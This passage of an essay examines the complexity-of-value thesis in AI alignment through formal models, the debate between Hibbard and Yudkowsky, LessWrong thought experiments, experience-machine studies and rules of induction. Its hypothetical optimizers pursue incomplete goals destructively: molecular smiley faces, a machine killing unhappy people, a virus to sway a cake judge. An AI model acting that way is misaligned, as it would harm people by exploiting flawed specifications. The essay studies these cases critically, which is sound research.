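Suppose, for example, that a machine has a million steps left and makes one paperclip per step. If it spends 1,000 steps on a search that improves its output by 1%, it gives up 1,000 paperclips and gains 9,990 over the remaining 999,000 steps. If another 1,000-step search would improve its output by only 0.05%, it would give up 1,000 paperclips to gain about 500, so it stops searching. A person might want to try something new anyway. Yudkowsky thinks we evolved boredom because it made our ancestors explore, and that we now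 want novelty even when it has no further use.

His reply depends on the machine eventually running out of discoveries worth making, which could take a very long time in a complicated universe. But the objection also works only if someone who can enjoy the variety experiences it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who spend their lives on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while AIs without consciousness search for a better one. This civilization explores a lot, but nobody experiences the exploration. So a machine's need to explore wouldn't guarantee varied lives if the machine could leave the exploring to something else.

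### How goods combine

The boredom case depends on whether more of one thing can make up for the absence of another. Suppose there are nine units of resources to divide among three goods, x, y and z. Under a goal that includes all three equally, each good would get three units. Under a goal that omits z, x and y would get 4.5 units each and z would get nothing, because spending on z would not advance the goal.

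One possibility is that the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts:

V = √x + √y + √z

With this rule, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The complete goal produces 3√3, or about 5.20. The incomplete goal produces 2√4.5, or about 4.24, which is 82% of the best total. Another possibility is that value is the cube root of the product:

V = ∛(xyz)

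The complete goal now produces 3 and the incomplete goal produces 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

The machine divides the resources the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from the omission alone whether the outcome is nearly the best or worthless. The gap between the rules widens as the number of goods increases. With eighteen goods, one for each heading on Frankena's list, a goal that omitted one good would yield 97% of the best total under the square-root rule, and a goal that included only one would still yield about 24%. If value were the eighteenth root of the product, omitting any single good would reduce the value to zero.

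Human values probably don't combine entirely as a sum or entirely as a product. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, since it's hard to see what good beauty or knowledge would do in a universe where nobody is aware of anything. Adventure looks more like one term in a sum. This mixture would fit Yudkowsky's view that some omissions are ruinous and others aren't.

The usual thought experiments measure the mixture poorly. People who refuse a world without friendship may think it's worthless, or they may think it's worth 82% of the best world and prefer the best one. To find out which, a critic would have to ask them to compare the world without friendship with an empty universe as well as with the best world.

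### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about what happens when a machine's objective leaves something out. They describe the state of the world, s, by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of those resources. Each attribute has a minimum level.

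The robot receives an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The objective rises with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run it pushes its objective as high as the constraint allows.

Their simplest theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If some of an omitted attribute were left, the robot could give up a little of it and use the resources to raise an included one. That's what happened to z in the budget example.

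The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which there is no limit to how bad things get. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, a robot with any incomplete objective of the kind described will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

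The proof starts with the state where the robot's objective scores highest among all possible states with a utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise one that the objective includes, and the objective scores higher in the resulting state. A robot that keeps improving its score must eventually pass the highest score possible with a utility of at least u, and utility is then below u.

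The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete objective that a robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a natural class of cases, where each good matters less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it there is. The robot then keeps trading away goods that are becoming scarcer and more valuable for goods that are already plentiful.

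The theorem's guarantee depends on an omitted attribute being able to fall far enough. In the budget example, z can't go below zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the outcome will be worse than the 82% under the square-root rule. Many other goods, such as friendships, can't fall below zero either. Freedom from suffering has no such floor, because a machine could in principle keep adding minds in pain. The theorem is most worrying when an objective omits a value like this and the suffering helps the machine achieve that objective.

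Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and the quality of engagement. In their simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level.

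Their formulas also let us calculate how much value remains. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system does best by raising each to about 7.07 and leaving the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5. People end up worse off than they were at the start, but they keep about 71% of the best total. The argument from omissions usually requires a result closer to worthless, not just worse than the starting point.

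The model also assumes that all the goods compete for resources. It doesn't cover a case where the machine can't achieve its objective without also producing the omitted good. Goertzel hoped growth and selves were linked in this way. The theorem supports the step from an omission to a bad outcome, but it would hold even if people valued only two things and the objective included one of them, so it isn't evidence that human values are complex.

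### Small errors instead of missing parts

The theorem is about objectives that give some attributes no weight. A goal could instead include everything people value but get the weights slightly wrong. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. She finds this an odd meaning for "fragile", because it implies little about smaller errors.

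Grace compares values to faces. You could call human faces fragile, she writes, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, much as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before machine learning showed how well a program could learn from examples.

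The budget example supports her distinction. If the goal includes z but gives it half the weight it should have, the machine maximizes √x + √y + ½√z and divides the nine units into 4, 4 and 1. Under the square-root rule, this outcome is worth 5, which is 96% of the best total. If value is really the cube root of the product, the same division is worth about 2.52, or 84% of the best, whereas leaving z out completely would make the outcome worth nothing.

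Grace's argument is a serious one against pessimism about AI, but it weakens the complexity-of-value thesis much less, because that thesis is about directly stated goals. Someone who tries to state human values in a few lines is like the child drawing from memory, and Grace agrees that people leave things out when they do this. Her argument supports having the machine learn values from data, which the thesis already allows. But it also leaves open the possibility that a short program could approximate all of human value the way a compressed photograph approximates a scene, with small errors everywhere and nothing missing.

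Generating faces also differs from pursuing a goal. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer would look for the image that scored highest on its learned measure of how facelike an image is. That image might be as far from a real face as Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are from real smiles.

Carlsmith considers a general version of this argument. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one over a limited range of options. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where the agreement may break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function would then be no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would find worthless. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that a goal has to be exactly right, because someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

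A difference in values can be ruinous by one side's standards and harmless by the other's, as it is between two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness against suffering, while negative utilitarians want only the least suffering. Both agree about curing painful diseases, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. The classical utilitarians would see the empty universe as a total loss, whereas the negative utilitarians would have no complaint about a universe of pure bliss, since it contains no suffering.

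Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. No two people have exactly the same values, so if every small difference ruined the outcome under extreme optimization, each person's ideal future would be worthless to nearly everyone else. Even a person whose values changed after reading a book or falling in love would become an enemy of their earlier self. A defender of fragility could answer that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

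Grace similarly argues that human values occupy a region, not a single point, so a machine whose values fell within that region would be no worse, on average, than another person being in charge. How close a machine's values must be to human values is a question of degree, and nobody knows the answer. If other people's ideal futures are fairly good by our standards, some differences in values are survivable, so a critic can't treat every difference as fatal.

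### A narrow target

Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, has given new support to the idea that good outcomes are rare. Its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) takes up a conclusion from an earlier essay in the same series, which it calls "no easy eutopia": without serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value.

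This worry applies to human futures as well as to futures under a badly designed machine. A civilization could avoid every familiar disaster and still lose most of the possible value through an unnoticed moral mistake. If so, the answer to Carlsmith's question about other people's ideal futures is less comforting than he expects.

But Forethought argues that this doesn't make great futures very unlikely. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to shape metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to make them fly. Evolution also produced wings, although very few genomes code for them. Forethought then asks whether people will aim at what is good and, if only some do, whether trade and compromise with people who have other aims could still lead to a mostly great future.

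The engineers in the flight comparison could test a wing, see it fail and change it. A machine with a fixed goal that omits friendship has no similar reason to add it, because the omission is not a failure by the machine's own measure.

"No easy eutopia" sets a high standard, since a future that falls far short of the best could still be very good. The standard in the complexity-of-value thesis is only an acceptably good future. A narrow target can also have a short description. Futures in which all the available matter has become diamond are an extremely small fraction of possible futures, but they take few words, and perhaps few bits, to specify. So the rarity of good futures doesn't show that a goal has to be long to pick one out.

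### Limited optimization and shared power

All these arguments are strongest when one machine pursues a fixed goal as far as it can. Weaker or more limited optimization can reduce the damage considerably. Suppose something prevents the machine in the budget example from taking the last half unit of z. It then gives 4.25 units each to x and y, and under the product rule the outcome rises from zero to about 2.08, which is 69% of the best possible. Protecting a small amount of the missing good recovers most of the value because the first units matter most.

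A goal with an upper limit might do even better. If the machine's goal is to get three units each of x and y, and more would add nothing, it leaves three units over, which people can use for z. But a powerful machine could always find something to do with spare resources, such as guarding against the small chance that it had miscounted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other limits. In one, the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Its objective can then be the person's utility with those attributes held at their current levels, so every improvement in the objective is a real improvement. But it is hard to build a machine that avoids affecting many things nobody has told it about.

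In the other, a person gives the robot a new objective at regular intervals. If the robot can behave as badly as possible between updates, the person should switch it off immediately, because it might destroy an enormous amount of some omitted good for a tiny gain. If the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can get a better result by choosing an objective that contains the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and replacing it when priorities change.

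Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a combination of the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. The robot changes only the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and holds everything else constant. Suppose the amounts of x, y and z start at 5, 3 and 1. Because z is the scarcest good and x the most plentiful, the person gives the robot an objective that includes only those two. The robot divides the six units of x and z equally between them, so all three goods end up at 3. This is the best outcome available, even though the objective left out y.

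This is a clear counterexample to the idea that leaving out a value always defeats a proposal. It doesn't refute the complexity-of-value thesis, because that thesis is about specifications that get no later advice, and here the person keeps supplying the missing information by choosing what the robot should work on.

Shared power can also make up for incomplete goals. If three machines each control three units of resources, and each spends everything on a different one of the three goods, together they produce three units of each. Yet no one would want any of the machines' goals to be in sole control. Carlsmith points out that much of human society already works this way. People with different values live together partly because no single person can rearrange the world to suit themselves.

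He doesn't think having many machines is enough. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, the mixture may be no better than a universe of paperclips. Agents that share human values need some of the power, or at least enough to protect what people value. In the example, z survives because one of the three machines wants it. If all three had wanted x or y, there would have been no z.

Dividing power among machines with simple goals doesn't remove the need to know what people value. If there are eighteen goods that don't substitute for one another, the designers would need a machine for each and would have to define all eighteen. If they gave the power to people instead, they wouldn't have to write the list, because the people would bring their own values.

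## Whether the critics' tests were fair

A critic can be right that an omission would ruin the future without refuting anyone's actual proposal, because the proposer meant a different goal or a different kind of machine. People whose proposals come out badly often say something like this. They say critics pick the weakest version of an idea, give it to an all-powerful and absurdly literal machine, argue in a format where only refutations count, and judge the outcome by gut feeling.

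### Hibbard's complaint

Bill Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had criticized a weak version of his plan for machines that learn to recognize human happiness, and their emails record the dispute in unusual detail. In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a goal of happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Hibbard answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

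The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked readers of several mailing lists to check a draft chapter on the risks of AI. The chapter used a passage from Hibbard's 2001 article to illustrate technical failure, in which a program does what it was coded to do but not what its programmer expected. Yudkowsky compared Hibbard's recognizer to the neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, and asked whether the galaxy would be covered in molecular smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published his.

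Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem". Hibbard's plan relied on reinforcement learning, in which a machine comes to repeat whatever earns it rewards. He used the term for a type of problem that many algorithms might solve, and counted evolution as an example, since survival rewards useful mutations. He had never said which algorithm a superintelligence would use, so he didn't count the failure of one primitive network as evidence about his plan. He wanted Yudkowsky to argue either that reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence or that it can't produce a friendly intelligence. In his view the smiley-face story did neither, because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a person. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these "obvious contradictory assumptions".

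Yudkowsky also complained of unfairness, because a proposer can always appeal to a different algorithm that "in some unspecified way, doesn't have a problem", and nobody can test an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

Hibbard also said that he no longer held the view in the quoted passage, and he withdrew the idea of hard-wiring the machine's recognition of humans and their emotions. He reasoned that people might one day be happier in other physical forms, so the machine should keep learning what counts as a person and as a happy one. He still wasn't sure that a hard-wired recognizer would inevitably fail, though he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize his 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused because he found no paragraph in it that would be as clear to an outside reader as the quoted passage, and because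 he thought both versions had the same flaw, but he offered to add a footnote about the change.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, listed six features that a fair example should include:

1. The machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
2. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
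3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to change the size of the population.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on people who need help.
5. It develops models of what makes each person happy in the long term.
6. It also models how people's interactions affect their happiness.

Some of these features fix known faults. Suppose happiness runs from −10 to 10, and a population of ten has eight people at 5 and two at −5. The average is 3. A machine that averages only the living can raise the average to 5 by killing the two unhappy people. If it must count the dead at −10, killing them lowers the average to 2. Yudkowsky compared the list of features to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and didn't test it.

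In his own argument, Yudkowsky distinguished telling things apart from classifying them as someone intends. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels are identical, but classifying them as intended takes information that isn't in the photographs. If the Army's researchers had wanted a network that separated cloudy days from sunny ones, they could have trained it on the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to detect tanks would have been a failure.

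He then imagined two sets of data, in an early version of the argument he published in *Magical Categories*. The programmers label the first set, which contains smiles but no smiley faces. The machine encounters smiley faces in the second set, once it is superintelligent. More computing power wouldn't help it classify them. The machine can already distinguish smiles from smiley faces, but it lacks information about which differences matter to the programmers.

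Hibbard conceded that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". He still expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. People disagree about some cases, but nearly everyone would say that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to any algorithm that learns from labels, so the charge that he had only a specific example fails. Hibbard was still entitled to a test of his best version, in which a machine keeps learning from people what they would call happiness. But that version is hardly a compact goal. It specifies the goal indirectly, which the complexity-of-value thesis permits, so Hibbard could have won the whole argument without refuting the thesis.

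### The Golem Genie's two properties

Muehlhauser and Helm begin their tests of moral theories by observing that every consistent set of moral principles seems to have some repugnant implication. A theory that is strict enough about promises, for example, might forbid someone on the way to a promised lunch from stopping to save a car crash victim. Philosophers propose a more sophisticated theory, others find a counterexample to it, and so on. The Golem Genie makes each counterexample much more serious because it will enforce one theory throughout the universe forever. Its name comes from the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what its owner tells it, with results the owner didn't want, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

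Muehlhauser and Helm trace the genie's bad results to its superpower, which lets it reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and to its literalness, meaning its lack of common sense.

It is fair to assume that the genie is extremely powerful, because the thesis is about powerful AI. Assuming that it takes goals literally looks more like a handicap the critic added to make the proposal fail. Suppose instead that the genie takes a goal the way a considerate employee takes an instruction. It would realize that someone who asked for smiles wanted people to be happy, and it wouldn't alter their faces. If asked to compress data, it would look for laws of physics rather than build Yudkowsky's encryption devices. If asked to minimize suffering, it would cure diseases, since most people who want less suffering don't want fewer people.

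A committed hedonist who asks for as much pleasure as possible means it, and a considerate genie would provide exactly that. It would also give an empty universe to a negative utilitarian who has thought about that outcome and still prefers it. A genie that didn't take requests literally would avoid the failures caused by poor proxies, but it would still produce these two outcomes, because neither depends on a misunderstanding.

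If the genie no longer takes the goal literally, the critic is also testing something different. A considerate genie can improve on the proposer's wording only because it has studied people and knows what "happy" means, so the goal has become an indirect specification. A directly stated goal has to contain everything the machine needs, so literal interpretation is part of this thesis rather than an extra handicap.

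The assumption would be unfair in a prediction about real machines, and most of the objections are to predictions of that kind. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that such scenarios depend on a strange definition of intelligence. He thinks a machine that took "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful.

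Defenders of the test answer that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. A superintelligence would know what its programmers meant, but it would act on that knowledge only if its goal gave it a reason to. A tax lawyer can understand what a legislature intended and still look for a loophole, because the client is paying for lower taxes. The programmers could try to give the machine the goal of doing what they mean, but they would have to do so before it was clever enough to help them interpret that goal.

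This last point depends on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Language models already interpret ordinary requests fairly well, and people can still correct them, so developers may be able to use that understanding when they shape the goals of a more powerful system. That would make indirect specification easier, but "maximize happiness" would still be an incomplete goal.

Yudkowsky illustrates the gap between a wish and its wording with a device that has no intelligence. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines an "Outcome Pump" that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone in a wheelchair uses it to save their mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother's body with a photograph and asks for it to be as far as possible from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls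 her into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people cite it as proof that he expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay is about how much information it takes to specify those values, which matters for setting a machine's goals.

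The example has the fault Hibbard complained about, because distance from the building is a poor first attempt at stating the wish. A wish for the mother to be alive and uninjured an hour from now would exclude both the explosion and the fall. Yudkowsky goes on to harder cases, such as a rescue that kills the family dog, or one that destroys every copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The cases show that many values can matter to a single rescue, but they don't show that a rescue has to respect all of them to be acceptable, and Yudkowsky himself would accept the death of the dog.

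### A game without a way to win

Much of the case against simple goals developed in online discussions, one of which was set up as a game. *The Friendly AI Game* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to propose utility functions for a safe AI, as formally or at least as accurately as they can. Other readers then explain why a superhuman intelligence with that utility function would do "hideously undesirable" things. The post gives three reasons for playing, in descending order of importance: it sounds like fun, it might help convince people that the problem is hard, and somebody might come up with a better idea than anyone has had before.

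The contest ranks convincing people that the problem is hard above solving it, which is a reason to doubt that its results are unbiased. Its rules also don't describe how a proposal could succeed. One player noticed this and asked whether avoiding disaster was enough, since a completely inert AI would do that.

Critics can look only for failures and still be fair. People who test locks do the same, and one way in is enough to fail a lock, but they have to open it. In the game, a critic can post any frightening story, and nobody has to check that the machine would score higher by acting as the story describes than by doing what the proposer intended.

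One player proposed two programs, A and B. Program B would act in the world, and its utility function would be a weighted average of the utility functions of everyone alive. Each person would count equally, and each want would count according to how strongly the person felt it compared with their other wants. Program A would keep B's utility function accurate. An opponent imagined hacking B's definition of a person to include an astronomical number of simple artificial minds, and using their weight in the average to take over the world.

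The opponent found a real gap, since the proposal doesn't define "person". But the story depends on a hacker who already has other goals. Program B itself would have no reason to change the definition, because the change would make the world worse according to its existing goal. The opponent also didn't name a value that the average leaves out. In any case, a machine that has to find out what everyone wants is working from an indirect specification.

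Another player asked only for one reasonably good cheesecake, as judged by a person. The machine would have about a day and should use as few resources as possible. Extra or better cakes would earn it nothing. If the local legal system found within a year that it had violated property law, it would score slightly worse than if it had done nothing. An opponent answered that the machine would engineer a virus to make the judge like the cake, and that its score wouldn't drop if the virus killed all of humanity after the deadline.

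The proposer had good answers to the virus objection. The machine would still have to bake something, so the virus could save it only the extra effort of making a decent cheesecake instead of a poor one. Baking takes about an hour, and in that time the machine would have to create the virus, infect the judge and wait for the infection to take effect. The virus would then have to go undetected for a year, and it would kill people only by chance. On these terms, the virus scores lower than the cake, so the refutation fails.

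The cheesecake goal's harmlessness doesn't make it a counterexample to the thesis. Another player objected that it was harmless only because it was so minor, like the inert AI. The thesis is about goals that would make a powerful AI bring about a good future, and a world with one more cheesecake is only about as good as it was before. Still, the critic lost this round, though a reader who skims the thread will probably remember it as one more proposal that drew an objection.

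### Experiments on the experience machine

Even when an outcome is described fairly, someone has to judge that it is bad. Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that draw a strongly intuitive response. Their argument against pleasure as a goal relies on our dislike of worlds that contain little else. If we dislike those worlds for some reason other than their lack of things we value, the goal of pleasure may omit nothing. Experimenters have studied the reasons for such dislike using Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of wonderful but unreal experiences.

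Most people turn down Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of the students who refused had reasons that the story rules out, such as the fear that the machine would malfunction.

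People may also refuse because they prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes studies in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could freely swap it for the other. Only about 10% swapped, although random assignment should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less.

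The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing Nozick's story. He told 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that there were three versions, with 24 students each. Of the students told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose reality, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 54% of those told nothing about their real lives.

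The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 13% with the large majority who refuse Nozick's offer, but the 13% reflects people's dislike of prison as well as their attachment to the life they know. The 54% is a fairer comparison with Weijers's 84%. The gap between those two figures still suggests a bias, though the 54% comes from 24 people and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The reversed story also changes more than the status quo, because people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains the results by status quo bias and aversion to risk.

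Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Of 82 students, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower than for Nozick's story. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to the stranger's divided past. He concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experiences matter to well-being.

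The half of respondents who chose the machine may not all be hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that life in Boris's machine is far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still give it up for enough pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three of them, or 90%, said he should choose reality.

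The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a serious mistake undermines this study: participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But people who thought so would presumably have split about evenly between the two answers. Rowland also asked participants to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice from Boris, so even a convinced hedonist with a small doubt might choose it just in case. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but we can learn little from it about how much.

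Relationships may account for much of that weight. In a later online survey, Weijers asked 140 people whether they themselves should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way. Of these, 68% said yes. Many people who refuse the machine seem to want contact with particular people more than contact with reality in general. That doesn't help the hedonist much, because people who prefer their real friends to the machine's enjoyable copies still want something besides pleasure.

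Philosophers don't appear to be much better judges of these stories. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) reports that 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had imagined the story wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of other people. The philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent.

All these experiments are about what would be best for one person, which isn't quite the question critics ask about a machine's goal. Some of Weijers's students refused because they had responsibilities to others. That answer is a mistake in a test of theories about well-being, because the question excludes it, but it is relevant evidence for choosing a superintelligence's goal, because it shows that people care about more than their own experiences.

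The experience machine is also much milder than the repeated bliss that critics expect from a superoptimizer. In 2021 Kelly Inglis tested something closer to that future, a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought it would be a good future to achieve. Some of the others may have been reacting to the strangeness of the idea, but that bias would have to be enormous to hide majority support.

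### Which refutations survive

The critics' refutation of pleasure holds up best. It doesn't depend on misreading the hedonist or on a machine that takes its instructions literally, and Rowland's results support the claim that pleasure leaves out something people value. The experiments do weaken one part of it, because about half of Weijers's students would choose Nozick's experience machine for Boris. Critics therefore can't use Nozick's story to show that a future of rich but unreal experiences would be unacceptable. They have to use the bleaker future of repeated or empty bliss, and argue that a machine told to maximize pleasure would produce it.

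Minimizing suffering also fails a fair test, at least for people who don't share the negative utilitarian's view that an empty universe is acceptable. The case against satisfying desires is weaker. A proposer could require the machine to satisfy the desires people have now, without rewiring anyone, and the critic would then need a new objection. But the machine would have to learn from people what they desire, so the proposal would no longer be a direct specification.

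The smile and compression goals fail only when the machine takes them literally. Taking a goal literally is a fair test if the goal is complete and directly stated, but these failures show that the goals are poor proxies for human value, not that they leave a value out. Neither side tested Hibbard's six-point plan, and nobody can fairly test the goal of joy, growth and choice until Goertzel or someone else settles on a definition of joy. The clearest omissions are therefore in goals that name a single value, which are the easiest targets for a critic.

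## What a series of failed proposals can show

Pleasure and the reduction of suffering fail as goals for most people even in a fair test. The inductive step is to treat failures like these as evidence about compact specifications nobody has written yet. The strength of this evidence depends on how well people searched for a goal that works, and on why their proposals failed.

### What proponents infer from the failures

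Proponents claim less for the failures than many of their readers do. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no central demonstration, and his main reason for expecting every short goal to fail is that short descriptions are rare. In Arbital's article he mentions Schmidhuber's compression goal only as "a further cautionary lesson". In *Value is Fragile* he rests his conclusion on about three quarters of the essays he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he doesn't count failed proposals.

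Muehlhauser and Helm are similarly careful. They concede that they can't test every theory, and they conclude from their intuition pumps that "we haven't yet identified" a moral theory that would produce a universe we want. They then turn to cognitive science, which they think may offer stronger evidence.

They do make an explicit inductive argument in their story of the Golem Genie. Nobody has found a fully satisfying moral theory in several thousand years, they write, so what are the chances that someone will find one in the fifty years before the genie returns? This question is about whether anyone will find a good theory in time, and one could exist even if nobody does.

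The complexity-of-value thesis is partly about discovery too. According to Arbital, it is true if no "reliably knowable" compact specification would achieve enough of the possible value. A formula would therefore refute it only if people could find and recognize that formula, even if doing so took two hundred years. So the failures have to support the prediction that every search people could make would fail, which is much harder to justify than a prediction about the next fifty years.

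### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published a formula for predictions of this kind in 1774. Suppose n proposals have failed and none has succeeded. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next one fails is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After twenty failures this is 21/22, or about 95%.

To derive the rule, let θ be the share of all compact specifications that fail. Laplace treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given θ, the probability that n proposals all fail is θⁿ, and the average of θⁿ over all values of θ is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule. The same steps give the probability that the next N proposals all fail:

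(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

The rule supports pessimism about meeting the genie's deadline. If we count 2,500 years of moral philosophy as fifty periods of fifty years, all unsuccessful, the probability of success in the next period is 1/52, or about 2%.

The rule gives the opposite result for the thesis itself. After twenty failures, the probability that the next 21 proposals all fail is one half. The probability that the next thousand all fail is about 2%, and it approaches zero as the number of further proposals grows. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan saw this consequence in 1847. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote his example of 100 examined cases that all agree and 1,000 unexamined ones. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the unexamined cases agreeing with the first 100.

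There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long, so the number of compact specifications is far larger than a thousand. With so many left to try, Laplace's rule makes it practically certain that at least one would be a good goal for an AI.

This can't be a sound way to reason about programs. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and finds that none of twenty 1,000-bit programs prints the resulting sequence. Laplace's rule would again make it practically certain that some other 1,000-bit program does. But 1,000-bit programs can print at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible results, so almost certainly none of them prints the right one.

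The error comes from the rule's assumptions. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the rule follows from treating all shares as equally likely and the trials as independent draws from the same source. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. He believed the Earth was 5,000 years old, so he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and put the probability of another at 1,826,214/1,826,215. But if every share is equally likely, the probability that θ is exactly 1 is zero before any test, so no number of failures could make it likely that all compact specifications fail.

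### Giving the universal claim a chance

The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this problem in 1918. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), he showed that on Laplace's assumptions a general law could almost never become probable until people had sampled nearly every case. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded in 1921 by giving the law itself some probability at the start.

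The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a new rule in 1932. Its simplest version gives the claim that all cases agree a starting probability of one half, and spreads the other half evenly over the possible shares of agreeing cases. After n agreeing cases, the probability of the universal claim is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Laplace gave the same number for the next case alone. Under Haldane's rule, twenty failed proposals would make it 95% probable that every compact specification fails.

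The same twenty failures can give the universal claim a probability of zero or 95%, depending on what we assume before seeing them. In Haldane's version, n failures multiply the odds of the claim by n + 1, so someone who began by giving it one chance in a thousand would raise that to only about 2% after twenty.

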